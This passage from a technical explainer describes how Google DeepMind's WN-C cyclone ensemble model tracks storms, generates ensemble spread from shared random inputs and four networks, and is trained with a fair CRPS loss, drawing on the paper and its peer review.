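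In the current version, the tracker also prunes unsuitable continuations as it advances each storm. It then has a position for the centre, which can lie between grid points. To get the storm's properties, it reads the property grids at that position by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values at the four surrounding grid points according to how close they are. If the centre is a fraction u of the way from west to east and a fraction v of the way from south to north, the result is

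s = (1 − u)(1 − v)s_SW + u(1 − v)s_SE + (1 − u)v s_NW + uv s_NE

where s_SW is the value at the south-western point, and so on.

The invented storm from above can illustrate this step. Suppose that the existence grid for six hours later has two bumps near the storm's last position, with peaks of 0.95 and 0.20. The tracker ignores the fainter bump because it is below 0.3. It puts the centre of the other one between four grid points, a quarter of the way from west to east and halfway from south to north. The wind speed grid has these values there:

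| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 92 knots | 96 knots |
| South | 96 knots | 100 knots |

A quarter of the way along the southern edge, the wind speed is 97 knots, and at the same place along the northern edge it is 93 knots. Halfway between these points it is 95 knots, which the tracker enters in the new row of the table. The tracker gets the pressure and wind radii the same way, then moves on to the next six-hourly grid, starting from the new position.

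Placing the centre between grid points makes the tracks slightly more accurate in the first days of a forecast. Rounding a position to the nearest point on a 28 km grid shifts it by about 11 km on average, which is a substantial part of the error early on but hardly matters once the forecast is off by hundreds of kilometres. Alet and colleagues compared their tracker with TempestExtremes on 2023 forecasts from the same network. Their tracker showed small but statistically significant gains in position accuracy at short lead times, and its gains in intensity accuracy were larger and lasted longer.

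### How averaging spoiled the wind radii

The first tracker on Weather Lab read the property grids by taking a weighted average over the area around the storm's centre, with more weight on points where the existence value was higher. The upgrade of 25 September 2025, which also introduced pruning, replaced this average with interpolation at the centre. Storm positions stayed similar, but with the same network, intensity forecasts improved noticeably and wind radius forecasts improved greatly.

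The team's explanation is that the network predicts the radii for a storm centred at a precise position, so an average mixes in predictions for storms centred elsewhere. These predictions can vary with position, even though the training grids have the same value throughout each disc, because the disc's exact position is uncertain when the network makes its forecast. For example, a storm that stays over warm water may be larger than one that passes 100 km closer to land.

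Another invented example shows the effect. Take five neighbouring grid points in a row, with the storm's centre on the middle one:

| | | | Centre | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Predicted 64-knot radius (km) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

The current tracker reads the value at the centre, 50 km. A weighted average of all five points gives

(0.6 × 20 + 0.9 × 40 + 1.0 × 50 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.6 × 20) / 4.0 = 36.5 km

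and makes the area of hurricane-force wind look much too small.

The width of the bumps may have made this worse. In a perfect bump, about 61% of the total existence value lies more than 120 km from the centre. If the old tracker averaged over the whole bump, it would have given most of the weight to points outside the disc, where the network's predictions are not checked during training.

For the 2025 season, the team evaluated three versions of the forecasts: one using only the old tracker, one using only the new tracker, and the live forecasts, which switched from the old tracker to the new one in September. The paper's main results use the new tracker. For most of the season, forecasters using WN-C therefore saw less accurate wind radii than those in the main results, even though the network's grids already contained the better information.

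### Storms that have not formed yet

A 15-day forecast has to include storms that don't exist at the start. The tracker has no initial position for these storms, so it uses a separate step to start their tracks. This step treats bumps in the existence grid as a proxy for cyclone activity, including the formation of new storms. What counts as formation depends on the training data. The network learned to produce a bump where forecasters would have entered a storm in IBTrACS, so it learned their working criteria without anyone writing them down.

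These criteria cover only tropical cyclones. IBTrACS includes mid-latitude storms only if they began as tropical cyclones, and the existence grid isn't meant to mark ordinary winter storms, however strong their winds.

The first draft of the paper stated that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis", the formation of tropical cyclones. A referee found this claim risky and, because cyclogenesis has no agreed definition, asked the authors to state their own and explain how it relates to the model's output. The referee suggested, for example, treating the existence grid as a sign of a developing storm and defining formation by an explicit threshold. They also wanted at least one test of formation forecasts that reported errors in time and place, preferably with separate results for each ocean.

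The authors removed the claim. They now use the term to refer to the tracker's step for new storms, and they added the remark about the existence grid as a proxy. They decided against the test, arguing that the exact time and place of formation are particularly noisy in the records and that other tests already cover formation indirectly. Those tests compare the predicted chance of a storm or damaging wind at each place with what happened, whether or not the storm existed when the forecast began. A model that missed new storms or predicted false ones would therefore score worse.

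This is a reasonable answer on the noise in the records, but the indirect tests can't replace a direct one. Their scores combine new storms with existing ones, and errors in formation with errors in track and size, so a model could score well overall and still be mediocre at predicting new storms. In the second round of review, the same referee asked for each model's hit rate, the share of actual storms that it predicted. The authors declined this too, saying it would be unfair to regional models, which don't always run for every storm. The published paper still lists cyclogenesis among the abilities it evaluates, through the same indirect tests.

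In their reply, the authors said they expected WN-C to be much better than ENS at predicting formation, but there is no direct test of this. They reasoned that WN-C has learned the criteria behind IBTrACS, whereas ENS tends to produce too many storms, which they acknowledged can have advantages.

The authors also report that NHC forecasters who were not involved in the paper asked for future versions of the model to stop relying on the forecasters' live judgement of whether a cyclone exists. The live tracker currently starts from storms that US forecasters have already listed, so its forecast for a listed storm is not fully independent evidence of whether that storm has formed.

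## How one starting state yields many different forecasts

WN-C starts every member of an ensemble from the same two analyses. A neural network with fixed parameters would turn them into the same forecast every time, so the model varies the network in two ways. Each member uses one of four separately trained networks for the whole 15 days and draws new random numbers at every six-hour step.

The random numbers account for aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even with a perfectly trained network. Two atmospheres can have identical values at every point of a 28 km grid but different thunderstorms between the points, and the weather can then develop differently. The four networks account for epistemic uncertainty, which arises because a limited record of past weather and an imperfect training procedure can't determine a network's best parameters exactly. Alet and colleagues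 therefore trained several networks, which can produce different forecasts even though they were all trained on the same weather record.

### Thirty-two random numbers

At the start of each step, WN-C draws 32 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies this list by a matrix to get another list of 32, which goes to every conditional layer-norm layer in the network. According to Alet and colleagues, the team first added the matrix as an implementation detail and later found that it seemed to help training.

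Layer normalisation is a standard operation that keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. At each node, it subtracts the mean of the node's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each number by a scale and adds a shift. In ordinary layer normalisation, the scales and shifts stay the same once training is over. In the conditional kind, they depend on an extra input, which in WN-C is the random list z:

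h′ₙ = γ(z) × (hₙ − μₙ) / σₙ + β(z)

Here hₙ is the list of numbers at node n, μₙ and σₙ are their mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the scales and shifts. Since γ and β don't depend on n, they are the same at every node on the globe. GenCast also has layers of this type, but their extra input indicates how much noise is left to remove.

The same scale and shift can still affect two places differently. Suppose one of the normalised numbers is 2.0 at a node north of a hurricane and −0.5 at a node in Siberia. A draw that gives a scale of 1.1 and a shift of 0.1 changes them to 2.3 and −0.45, so the first number moves six times as far as the second. The following layers combine many such changes, so the effect of a draw depends on the weather.

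Alet and colleagues describe the procedure as drawing a new network at each step:

θ = θ* + Δε

θ contains the parameters that the network uses in this step, θ* contains their average values, and ε is the list of 32 random numbers. The matrix Δ has one column for each random number and converts the list into changes in the parameters. Training sets θ* and Δ, so during a forecast only ε varies. In practice the changes affect only the scales and shifts, and the network's other parameters keep their values from θ*. The team could have varied all the parameters, but conditional normalisation was efficient and worked well, according to the authors' replies in the *Peer Review File*.

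The replies also note that this is equivalent to a fixed network with random numbers as an extra input, but they describe it as altering the parameters because ENS similarly varies uncertain elements of its parametrisations. The comparison is limited because ECMWF's scientists chose elements with a physical meaning, such as a setting for convection, whereas the 32 numbers in WN-C have no assigned meaning. A forecaster therefore can't trace a member's unusual track to, say, weaker convection. *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of models that inject noise throughout the network by conditional normalisation, and adds that the approach makes training more computationally demanding. It proposes adding noise at three scales in the decoder instead, which lets users widen or narrow the ensemble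 afterwards.

The team did not test other distributions for the random numbers. The choice probably matters little, because normally distributed inputs don't have to produce normally distributed forecasts. After 24 layers of non-linear processing, the forecasts can split into one group in which the storm turns north and another in which it continues west, with few in between.

### Why the whole globe changes together

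A single step has about 87 million weather values as output, and all the randomness in them comes from 32 numbers. For small values of ε, the change in output i is approximately

δXᵢ ≈ Σₖ Jᵢₖ εₖ

where k runs from 1 to 32 and Jᵢₖ is the sensitivity of output i to random number k. The covariance of two outputs, which measures how far they vary together, is then

Cov(δXᵢ, δXⱼ) ≈ Σₖ Jᵢₖ Jⱼₖ

Neighbouring points usually have similar weather, and the same network processes them, so their sensitivities to the noise tend to be similar too. A draw that strengthens the wind at one point usually strengthens it at the other. If separate noise were added at each point, the covariance between the two points would be zero and the map would have speckle, a grainy pattern in which neighbouring values differ for no physical reason.

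Speckle would also make an ensemble misleading about storm tracks. Suppose the wind over 100 grid points steers a hurricane, and the members' winds vary by about 2 metres per second at each point. If the variations are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average wind over the area varies by only 0.2 metres per second, which moves the storm by 17 km in a day. If all the points vary together, the average varies by the full 2 metres per second, which moves the storm by 173 km. Both ensembles have the same spread at every point, but the one with independent variations would greatly understate the uncertainty in the track.

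The evidence that WN-C needs shared noise is informal. The *Peer Review File* reports fine-grained artefacts when independent noise was injected at the network's input or output, but it doesn't rule out that such noise could work with more engineering.

Alet and colleagues suggest that sharing so few numbers could cause the faint honeycomb patterns in some forecasts, because it may force nearby points to vary together more than they should. They think a slightly longer list of numbers might remove the patterns while keeping the weather coherent.

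### How two other models add noise

AIFS-CRPS is an AI ensemble model from ECMWF, named after the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a set of forecasts against what happened. It also uses conditional normalisation, but with different noise at each location. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) reports that the version called AIFS-ENS draws separate noise for 40,320 nodes at every step of every member. The network can learn to smooth this noise. The AIFS-CRPS developers still had to penalise variance in the ensemble and apply a smoothing filter to suppress fine-grained artefacts, according to the WN-C authors' replies to the referees.

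NeuralGCM combines a physics model with neural networks, and its random inputs are already smooth. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes them as 20 random fields, patterns that cover the globe and change gradually from place to place. At the start of training, their length scales range from 85 km to 10,000 km. According to the WN-C paper, NeuralGCM also needed a filter, which acts on the spectrum of length scales.

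The fields that NeuralGCM uses also change gradually, on scales from 30 minutes to 60 hours. ENS varies its physics in a similar way, with patterns that last for days or weeks. WN-C draws a completely new list every six hours, so each list affects later steps only through the weather it helped predict.

A later result weakens the case for using only a few random numbers. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that training was stable with many random inputs after the training score gained a term that compares forecasts and observations by length scale. WN-C's 32 numbers are a simple way to avoid speckle, but other designs can also work.

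### Four networks

The four networks have the same design and the same training data, but each started training from different random parameters. They ended up with different values of θ* and Δ. This technique is a deep ensemble, and it approximates a calculation that nobody can do exactly. Ideally, a forecast would include every possible network, weighted by how plausible it is given the training data D:

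p(future | past, D) = ∫ p(future | past, network) p(network | D) d(network)

WN-C replaces the integral with an average over four networks:

p(future | past, D) ≈ ¼ Σⱼ p(future | past, network j)

To draw from this average, the system assigns each member a network j and keeps it for all 60 steps. At step t, member i then uses the parameters

θᵢₜ = θ*ⱼ + Δⱼ εᵢₜ

where the random list εᵢₜ is new at each step but θ*ⱼ and Δⱼ stay the same. Keeping the network makes sense because a flaw in a network doesn't go away after six hours. If one of the four tends to move storms slightly too slowly, it will do so at every step. A member that switched networks at random would average out such tendencies, and the ensemble would understate the doubt about which network is right.

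### Choosing 50 or 1,000 members

For each live forecast, Google DeepMind generates 16 members from each of the four networks, 64 in total. The standard ensemble uses 50 of these, 12 from each network and one more from each of the first two. ENS also has 50 perturbed members, so the two ensembles are easy to compare.

For the large ensemble, the system generates another 240 members from each network. With the original 64, this makes 1,024 members, which the same balanced selection reduces to 1,000.

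| | Standard ensemble | Large ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Members generated per network | 16 | 256 |
| Members generated in total | 64 | 1,024 |
| Members used from networks 1 and 2 | 13 each | 250 each |
| Members used from networks 3 and 4 | 12 each | 250 each |
| Members used in total | 50 | 1,000 |

The large ensemble gives a better estimate of rare outcomes, but it uses the same four networks. It draws random numbers 20 times as often, yet still represents uncertainty about the network with only those four. If all four share a flaw, for instance because of an error in the training data, all 1,000 members will share it too.

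The balanced selection also makes the members not fully independent, since choosing one from the first network leaves fewer places for others from it. Some standard formulas for scoring ensembles assume independence. Alet and colleagues compared two versions of their main score, one of which makes this assumption, and got almost the same results.

### One network or four

The published tests don't show how much WN-C gains from having four networks. In the preprint's comparison with GenCast, the full weather-only model did better than a single small network, but it also had larger networks and shorter steps.

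Another test in the preprint used 12-hour steps throughout and measured how useful the predicted storm tracks would be for deciding whether to prepare. One small network trained only on single steps did at least as well as GenCast. Training it on longer sequences improved the result, and the version with four larger networks did best. The size and number of networks again changed together.

A referee asked what happens with fewer than four networks. The authors replied that they had to settle on a number because each network requires a complete training run. They had informally tried more than four and seen no significant gains, but had not explored this thoroughly enough to publish a comparison. Their reply gives no results for one, two or three networks.

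The team could test fairly directly, without new training, whether the four networks contribute useful variety. They could compare 48 members from one network with a mixed ensemble of 12 members from each of the four, and repeat this for each network. A clearly better result from the mixed ensemble would indicate that the variety is useful.

Some evidence suggests that one network can produce enough spread alone. WN-C Mini, a smaller version with a one-degree grid, has a single network, so all its variety comes from the random numbers. Alet and colleagues found that it was mostly better than earlier models at forecasting storms. Its ensemble members were too spread out at short lead times, which the team attributes to the coarser input. WN-C Mini differs from the full model in too many ways to settle the question, but its ensemble keeps its spread with only one network.

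### Two members of one forecast

A hypothetical storm illustrates how two ensemble members, A and B, can diverge. The storm is moving west across the tropical Atlantic, and high pressure to its north keeps it from turning. Both members use the same network and start from the same analyses, so they differ only in their random numbers.

In the first step, member A's draw makes the high slightly weaker and member B's makes it slightly stronger. After six hours, the storm's positions in the two members are only 4 km apart. From the third step on, the two members share no input.

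| Hours ahead | Distance between the storms (km) | Wind speed in A (knots) | Wind speed in B (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 61 | 62 |
| 12 | 9 | 63 | 65 |
| 24 | 25 | 66 | 70 |
| 48 | 80 | 73 | 84 |
| 72 | 220 | 75 | 100 |
| 120 | 850 | 60 | 120 |

By the second day, A's storm is a little farther north and close to a gap in the high. On the third day it enters the gap and turns north, where strong winds higher in the atmosphere disrupt it. B's storm misses the gap, stays over warm water and becomes a major hurricane. The intensities diverge because the storms are in different surroundings. The difference between the two forecasts passes from one step to the next only through the weather grids.

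While the differences are small, a formula describes both causes of the growth. Let δₜ be the difference between the two members' inputs at step t. Then

δₜ₊₁ ≈ Mδₜ + J(ε_A − ε_B)

The matrix M carries the existing difference forward and can enlarge it, as the linearised physics model does in ECMWF's singular vectors. The second term adds a new difference from the latest random draws. At the first step δ is zero, so the whole difference comes from the second term. Later, the growth of earlier differences can dominate, especially when a storm is near a point where it could follow either of two tracks. If A and B used different networks, they would also diverge because the networks have different tendencies, even with identical random numbers.

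### The starting state is the same for every member

In ENS, δ is not zero at the beginning, because the members start from different states. WN-C treats its analyses as exact.

WN-C represents uncertainty about the model and about unresolved processes, but it does not sample uncertainty in the starting state, according to the authors' reply in the *Peer Review File*. The first draft of the *Nature* paper discussed uncertainty in the starting state as though the method covered it. A referee questioned this because the model never perturbs the analysis, and the authors agreed and corrected the text.

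As a result, all members start with the same errors. If the analysis makes the high in the example too weak, the high is too weak at the start of all 50 members, and generating 1,000 members doesn't correct this. In ENS, some members would probably start with a stronger high.

Training can compensate for part of this. The analyses in the training data also had errors, which contributed to the differences between the network's predictions and the weather that followed. Because the training score penalises ensembles that are too narrow, the network can learn to use the random numbers to cover the usual effect of analysis errors as well as other sources of forecast error. The preprint by Alet and colleagues reports results consistent with this. For several weather variables in 2023, the ratio of the members' spread to the error of their average was very close to the ideal value of 1 at all lead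 times.

That ratio is an average over many forecasts, but the quality of an analysis varies from day to day. ECMWF's parallel assimilations can differ more where observations are scarce, such as around a storm in a remote part of the ocean. WN-C receives no information about the observations behind its analysis. It can learn that certain weather patterns are hard to predict, but its input doesn't directly distinguish a well-observed storm from a poorly observed one that looks the same on the grid.

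Perturbing the starting state alone isn't enough either. ECMWF started an earlier AI model, which had no randomness of its own, from the ensemble's 50 different states. Clare, in *AIFS a data driven probabilistic weather forecasting system*, showed that the spread of the forecasts was well below their error, so the resulting ensemble was overconfident.

NeuralGCM partly combines the two approaches. It feeds ten of its random fields into the encoder once, at the start of a forecast, so its members differ from the beginning. Developers could also start WN-C from ECMWF's different analyses, but they might have to retrain it, because its random numbers may already cover much of the usual uncertainty in the starting state. Using different analyses as well would then count that uncertainty twice and make the ensemble too wide.

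## How the model is trained, and whether scoring each point alone gives coherent weather

Training sets the roughly 180 million parameters of each WN-C network. The network makes a forecast from past weather conditions, a formula scores it against the weather that followed, and an algorithm changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Each network goes through 575,000 of these updates. The formula scores every variable at every grid point separately, so it isn't obvious why the predicted values should fit together into realistic weather maps.

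### The weather archives

Most of the training uses ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather, at six-hour intervals from 1 January 1979 to 15 January 2018. This gives about 57,000 snapshots. ECMWF produced all of them with the version of its forecasting system that it ran for most of 2016.

ERA5 isn't available in real time, so a live forecast can't start from it. It also includes some hindsight, because ECMWF assimilates observations in 12-hour windows and the ERA5 state for midnight draws on measurements made as late as 09:00. For the last stage of training, the team switched to the operational analyses from which ECMWF starts its main high-resolution forecast. WN-C starts its live forecasts from the same kind of data. Each analysis uses only observations that were available at the time and made within three hours of the analysis time, and comes from whichever version of the physics model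 ECMWF was then running. The analyses go back only to 2016, so by the end of 2022 there were about 10,000 snapshots, compared with 57,000 in ERA5.

Both of WN-C's training archives use a physics forecast to fill the gaps between observations, so the network learns from maps in which the winds and pressures already largely fit together. Alet and colleagues note that WN-C also benefited, through its training data, from the advances in physics modelling that improved the storm tracks of ENS.

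WN-C can still become more accurate than ECMWF's physics model, which helped produce its training data, because the target in each training example is a later analysis that includes newer observations. If the physics model tends to move storms too slowly, these observations shift the storm in the analysis towards its true position, and the network learns from the corrected position.

Errors that the observations don't correct pass into the network. Google DeepMind acknowledges this in *WeatherNext 3*, its paper on a later model. That model also learns from weather stations and satellite estimates of precipitation. WN-C's precipitation data is weak. The team took it from ERA5 in every stage because the operational analyses have no usable values, and left precipitation out of the preprint's main figures because they weren't confident in the reference data. The tests of the other weather variables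 compare the forecasts with ECMWF's analyses, so they can't reveal errors that the two share.

### Six stages

The training begins with an easier version of the task and moves towards the real one.

| Stage | Data | Grid | Forecast step | What learns | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA5 | 1° | 12 hours | all but the storm output | 400,000 |
| 2 | ERA5 | 1° | 6 hours | all but the storm output | 100,000 |
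| 3 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | all but the storm output | 32,000 |
| 4 | ERA5, storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | storm output only | 5,000 |
| 5 | ERA5, storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | everything | 20,000 |
| 6 | operational analyses, storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | everything | 18,000 |

About 87% of the updates use the coarser one-degree grid. Each update uses 64 examples, so stage 1 alone processes 25.6 million examples. Training repeats each situation in the archive hundreds of times.

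The last part of the network, the storm output, produces the storm grids. It starts to learn in stage 4, while all the other parameters stay fixed. (One caption in the Supplementary Information lists the storm records as starting in stage 3, but the storm output doesn't learn before stage 4.) A new output starts with random parameters and makes large errors. This warm-up presumably keeps those errors from disturbing what the network has already learned about the weather. From stage 5 onwards, errors in the storm predictions can change parameters throughout the network.

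The adjustments get smaller as training proceeds. The learning rate, which scales them, peaks at 8 × 10⁻⁴ in stage 1, 8 × 10⁻⁵ in stages 2 to 5, and 8 × 10⁻⁷ in the last 6,000 updates of stage 6. By then the network has done most of its learning, and large adjustments could undo it.

### A new model for each test year

While developing the weather model, the team compared its forecasts with the weather of 2022. It then finalized the design and the training procedure. The team trained the networks on data up to the end of 2022 for the tests on the 2023 season, and on data up to the end of 2023 for the tests on the 2024 season.

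Two referees asked why the team had retrained the model between the test years. Alet and colleagues replied that this imitates real use, since a forecaster in 2024 could have used a model trained on 2023 data. The team never tested a network on a season included in its training data. The ERA5 data ends in January 2018, so the extra year can only enter through stage 6. The combined results for 2023 and 2024 come from two sets of networks with the same design.

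### Scoring two members

The training score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the predicted chance that a quantity, such as the temperature at one grid point, will be at most z, and let y be the value that occurs. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and only a forecast that is both certain and correct scores zero.

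An ensemble consists of individual values, so the team uses an estimate called the fair CRPS. For N members x₁, …, x_N, it is

fCRPS = (1/N) Σₙ |xₙ − y| − (1 / 2N(N−1)) Σₙ Σₘ |xₙ − xₘ|

The first term is the members' average error. The second gives credit for differences between the members. During training the network makes two forecasts from each example, with separate random numbers, and the formula becomes

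fCRPS = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

For forecasts of a storm's wind speed in knots, this gives:

| Two forecasts | Actual wind | Average error | Credit for difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 and 80 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 and 70 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With two members, the score is zero if the actual value lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer one. Forecasts of 0 and 200 knots would score zero for an actual wind of 75 knots, so the formula seems to favour implausibly wide ensembles.

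A wide ensemble doesn't win on average, because the network can't place one forecast on each side of the truth. The two members draw their random numbers independently, and often both end up on the same side. Suppose the weather data leaves two possibilities for a storm, 60 or 80 knots, with equal chances. Three networks would get these average scores:

| What each member predicts | Average score |
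|---|---|
| always 70 knots | 10 |
| 60 or 80 knots, with equal chances | 5 |
| 40 or 100 knots, with equal chances | 15 |

The third network scores zero whenever its members differ. But half the time they agree, and then both are wrong by 20 or 40 knots. The second network does best because its probabilities match the true ones. CRPS is a strictly proper score, meaning the true distribution has a better average score than any other.

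The table also indicates why this kind of training avoids blurred maps. A model that makes a single forecast and learns to minimise its average error scores best by forecasting a compromise between the possible futures, which smooths out sharp features such as fronts. Under CRPS, the compromise of 70 knots gets twice the penalty of a forecast that picks either of the two real possibilities with equal chance.

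### Why two are enough

The score requires at least two ensemble members because it gives credit for differences between them. With only one, the network would learn to ignore its random numbers. An individual score from two members can be misleading, but the average over many random draws equals the CRPS of the network's full distribution.

The same holds for the gradient, the list of numbers that gives how a small change in each parameter would change the score. The network draws its random numbers first, then calculates the forecast from them with ordinary differentiable operations. Training can therefore hold the draw fixed and calculate how the parameters, including those that control the effect of the noise, should change. Each gradient depends on the random numbers drawn, but it is correct on average. A simpler estimate of CRPS, which divides the second sum by 2N², would give two members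 half as much credit for their differences, which tends to make ensembles too narrow.

More members would make each gradient less noisy but wouldn't change its average. With two members instead of four, each update can cover twice as many weather situations for the same amount of computing, and Alet and colleagues found this more useful than adding members.

The fair score has a known weakness when one of the two members matches the outcome exactly, because the other can then take any value without changing the score. For example, forecasts of 75 and 200 knots score zero when the actual wind is 75 knots. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* describes the same problem for larger ensembles when most members match the outcome. The developers of AIFS-CRPS therefore mixed in some of the biased score, but WN-C uses the fair version alone. Exact matches are unlikely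 for quantities such as temperature, and on other training examples the score still penalises a member that strays too far.

### Which errors count most

The loss, the single number that training tries to reduce, is a weighted average of these scores:

L = (1/B) Σ_d (1/G) Σᵢ aᵢ fCRPSᵢ,d

Here d runs over the B = 64 examples in an update, and i runs over the G combinations of variable, level and grid point. The weight aᵢ determines how much each score counts.

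The weights vary considerably, as Alet and colleagues explained to a referee who had assumed they were about equal. The weather variables have the same weights as in GraphCast, except that the weight for geopotential is halved to 0.5. The team made this change because larger networks had begun to overfit, that is, to learn peculiarities of the training data that don't recur in new weather.

Storm existence, wind speed and central pressure have a weight of 10, because storms are rare on the grid. Even with this weight, the roughly 60 grid points that hold a storm's wind speed count only as much as 600 points with a weight of 1.

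Alet and colleagues note that the honeycomb patterns tend to appear in detailed variables with small weights. The small weights may contribute to the patterns, because training does little to correct errors that add little to the loss.

### Practising on longer forecasts

Through stage 5, the network makes only single-step forecasts, always from real analyses. But in a 15-day forecast it soon has to work from its own predictions, which contain errors that no analysis has. Stage 6 prepares it for this by training it on increasingly long rollouts. It gets 8,000 updates on single steps, 4,000 on two steps, and 1,000 on each length from three to eight steps.

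In a two-step example, the loss is the average over both steps. Training traces the error at 12 hours back through both passes, so it can change the first forecast to improve the second. Each of the two members continues from its own earlier predictions, so the score at the eighth step measures how much two complete forecasts differ after two days.

The model trains on forecasts of up to two days. Each step covers six hours, and both the Supplementary Information and the preprint give a maximum of eight steps, so the team must have been wrong when it told a referee that training covers three days. A full forecast runs for 15 days, so its last 13 are beyond the length used in training.

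The same referee asked whether later steps should count less in the loss, since they are harder to predict and two members give a noisy score. Alet and colleagues replied that equal weights keep the model stable and make the loss depend more on the later steps, which they expect to help at lead times beyond those used in training. They also pointed out that most training uses single steps, so the network is already good when the rollouts begin.

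Alet and colleagues found that a few forecasts from a smaller, weather-only version trained without rollouts broke down into maps full of artefacts. They looked for such cases by inspecting forecasts with unusually large errors or unusual spectra, and estimated that about 0.1% had failed by day 15, or about one member in an ensemble of 1,000. They found no such failures in the evaluated networks with rollout training. The search was informal, but it suggests that training on two-day rollouts makes forecasts more robust well beyond two days.

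### What the score can't detect

CRPS scores marginal distributions, each of which gives the probabilities of one variable's possible values at one place and time. A storm forecast depends on the joint distribution, which also gives the probabilities of combinations, such as strong winds in two towns at once. An ensemble can get every marginal distribution right and still get the joint distribution badly wrong.

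Take two neighbouring towns that will both have winds of 40 knots or both have 80, with equal chances. Three ensembles give each town the correct odds but combine the towns differently. Their average scores are:

| How the ensemble combines the towns | Each town alone | Average of the two winds | Stronger of the two winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both winds always equal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Winds independent | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
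| One wind always strong, the other weak | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Only the first ensemble is realistic, but all three would have the same loss for a single step. In a more extreme example from the preprint, each location has its own model. Each model could have a perfect score, and the combined map would still have no realistic spatial pattern.

One referee's main scientific objection to the paper was that the ensemble could be reliable at each point and still have the wrong amount of variation at each length scale, or break the balance between variables. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* supports this concern in general. It explains that CRPS loses its guarantee when a model adds up scores over many places, and reports that models trained this way tend to have too little fine detail.

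Rollouts slightly weaken the objection. Tomorrow's wind in one town depends on today's pattern over a whole region, so an incoherent map at the first step leads to worse scores at later ones. The loss over several steps therefore contains some indirect information about the joint distribution. But this can't fully explain WN-C's results, because a version trained only on single steps also did well in the tests.

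### Areas, wind speeds and layers of air

GenCast is a useful comparison because its training does target the joint distribution of the next weather map. The team added several tests against GenCast in response to the referee, using ECMWF's analyses for 2023 as the truth.

The first set works like the last two columns of the table. Alet and colleagues divided the maps into areas between 120 and 3,828 km across, took the average or the maximum of a variable in each, and calculated the CRPS of these values. WN-C beat GenCast on the averages in 100% of the combinations of variable, level, lead time and area size, and on the maxima in 99%.

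The second set combines variables. Wind speed is √(u² + v²), where u is the eastward wind and v the northward wind, and WN-C predicts the two components separately. Its ensemble members must combine these components correctly to give the right odds of a strong wind. WN-C's CRPS for wind speed at 10 metres was about 10% better than GenCast's at short lead times.

The team also tested the thickness of the layer of air between the 500 and 300 hPa pressure surfaces, for which WN-C was about 15% better at short lead times. Thickness matters for cyclones because it depends on temperature. If the layer warms by 1 °C, it gets about 15 metres thicker, so the warm core of a storm appears as a local bulge. The uncertainty in the thickness T depends on how the heights of the two surfaces vary together:

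Var(T) = Var(h₃₀₀) + Var(h₅₀₀) − 2 Cov(h₃₀₀, h₅₀₀)

In real weather, the two heights usually rise and fall together, so their covariance is large and the thickness is more certain than either height. An ensemble that varied the heights independently would have far too much spread in thickness.

Both advantages shrink as lead time increases. In the preprint's tests of the weather-only model, they fell from 10.4% and 15.6% at short lead times to 1–2% at long ones.

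These results are good, but they don't separately measure how well WN-C captures the correlations between points. WN-C also beats GenCast at single points, by an average of 7.3%, and more accurate values at each point improve the pooled and combined scores too. A model with slightly worse correlations could therefore still score better if its forecasts at individual points were accurate enough. In the preprint, though, WN-C's average advantage was 8.7% for area averages and 7.5% for area maxima, compared with 6.5% at single points. These averages may not cover exactly the same cases, but they don't suggest that WN-C loses its advantage when the score depends on several points together.

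Another referee noted that one could measure the dependence between variables directly. Alet and colleagues answered that they had chosen wind speed and thickness for their practical importance. They did not add a test of physical balance, which the first referee had also suggested. One such test could use the existing forecasts to check whether the predicted thickness of a layer agrees with its predicted temperature and humidity in every member.

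The clearest evidence comes from the reduced single-step version, which was one network of GenCast's size trained only on marginal scores. Alet and colleagues ran the same tests on it, and it still generally did better than GenCast. Size, rollouts and the combination of several networks therefore can't explain why the forecasts are coherent.

### The amount of detail

Power spectra can show whether a forecast is blurred, meaning that it lacks small-scale variation. WN-C's spectra generally match those of the analyses, and the preprint reports no blurring even on day 15. By this measure, the model avoids the usual weakness of CRPS training.

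Its errors go in the other direction, toward too much fine variation. In smooth variables such as geopotential at 500 hPa, it has more of this excess than GenCast, and the excess includes a small spike at the mesh spacing. The spike is orders of magnitude weaker than the main weather patterns, so it hardly affects the forecast. Near-surface temperature also gains a little too much fine variation at long lead times.

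A map could have the correct spectrum and still have its fronts and storms in impossible arrangements, because the spectrum measures how much variation there is at each scale but not where it is. The spectrum also describes individual members, while the joint distribution describes how the members differ.

### Storms in the weather maps

Tropical cyclones are a more direct test of whether scoring each point alone gives coherent weather. When Alet and colleagues ran the TempestExtremes tracker on WN-C's weather maps alone, its position errors were close to those of the model's own tracker.

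For this to work, each storm's pressure minimum and warm core have to persist and move together from one map to the next, which random noise at separate points would rarely produce. The result is evidence that the model's cyclones, the feature that matters most here, are coherent between neighbouring points, between variables at different heights and over time. It isn't evidence about the rest of the atmosphere. It could also miss some failures, because a storm that fell apart in a member's weather map would drop out of the average position instead of adding a large error.

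### The proposed explanation

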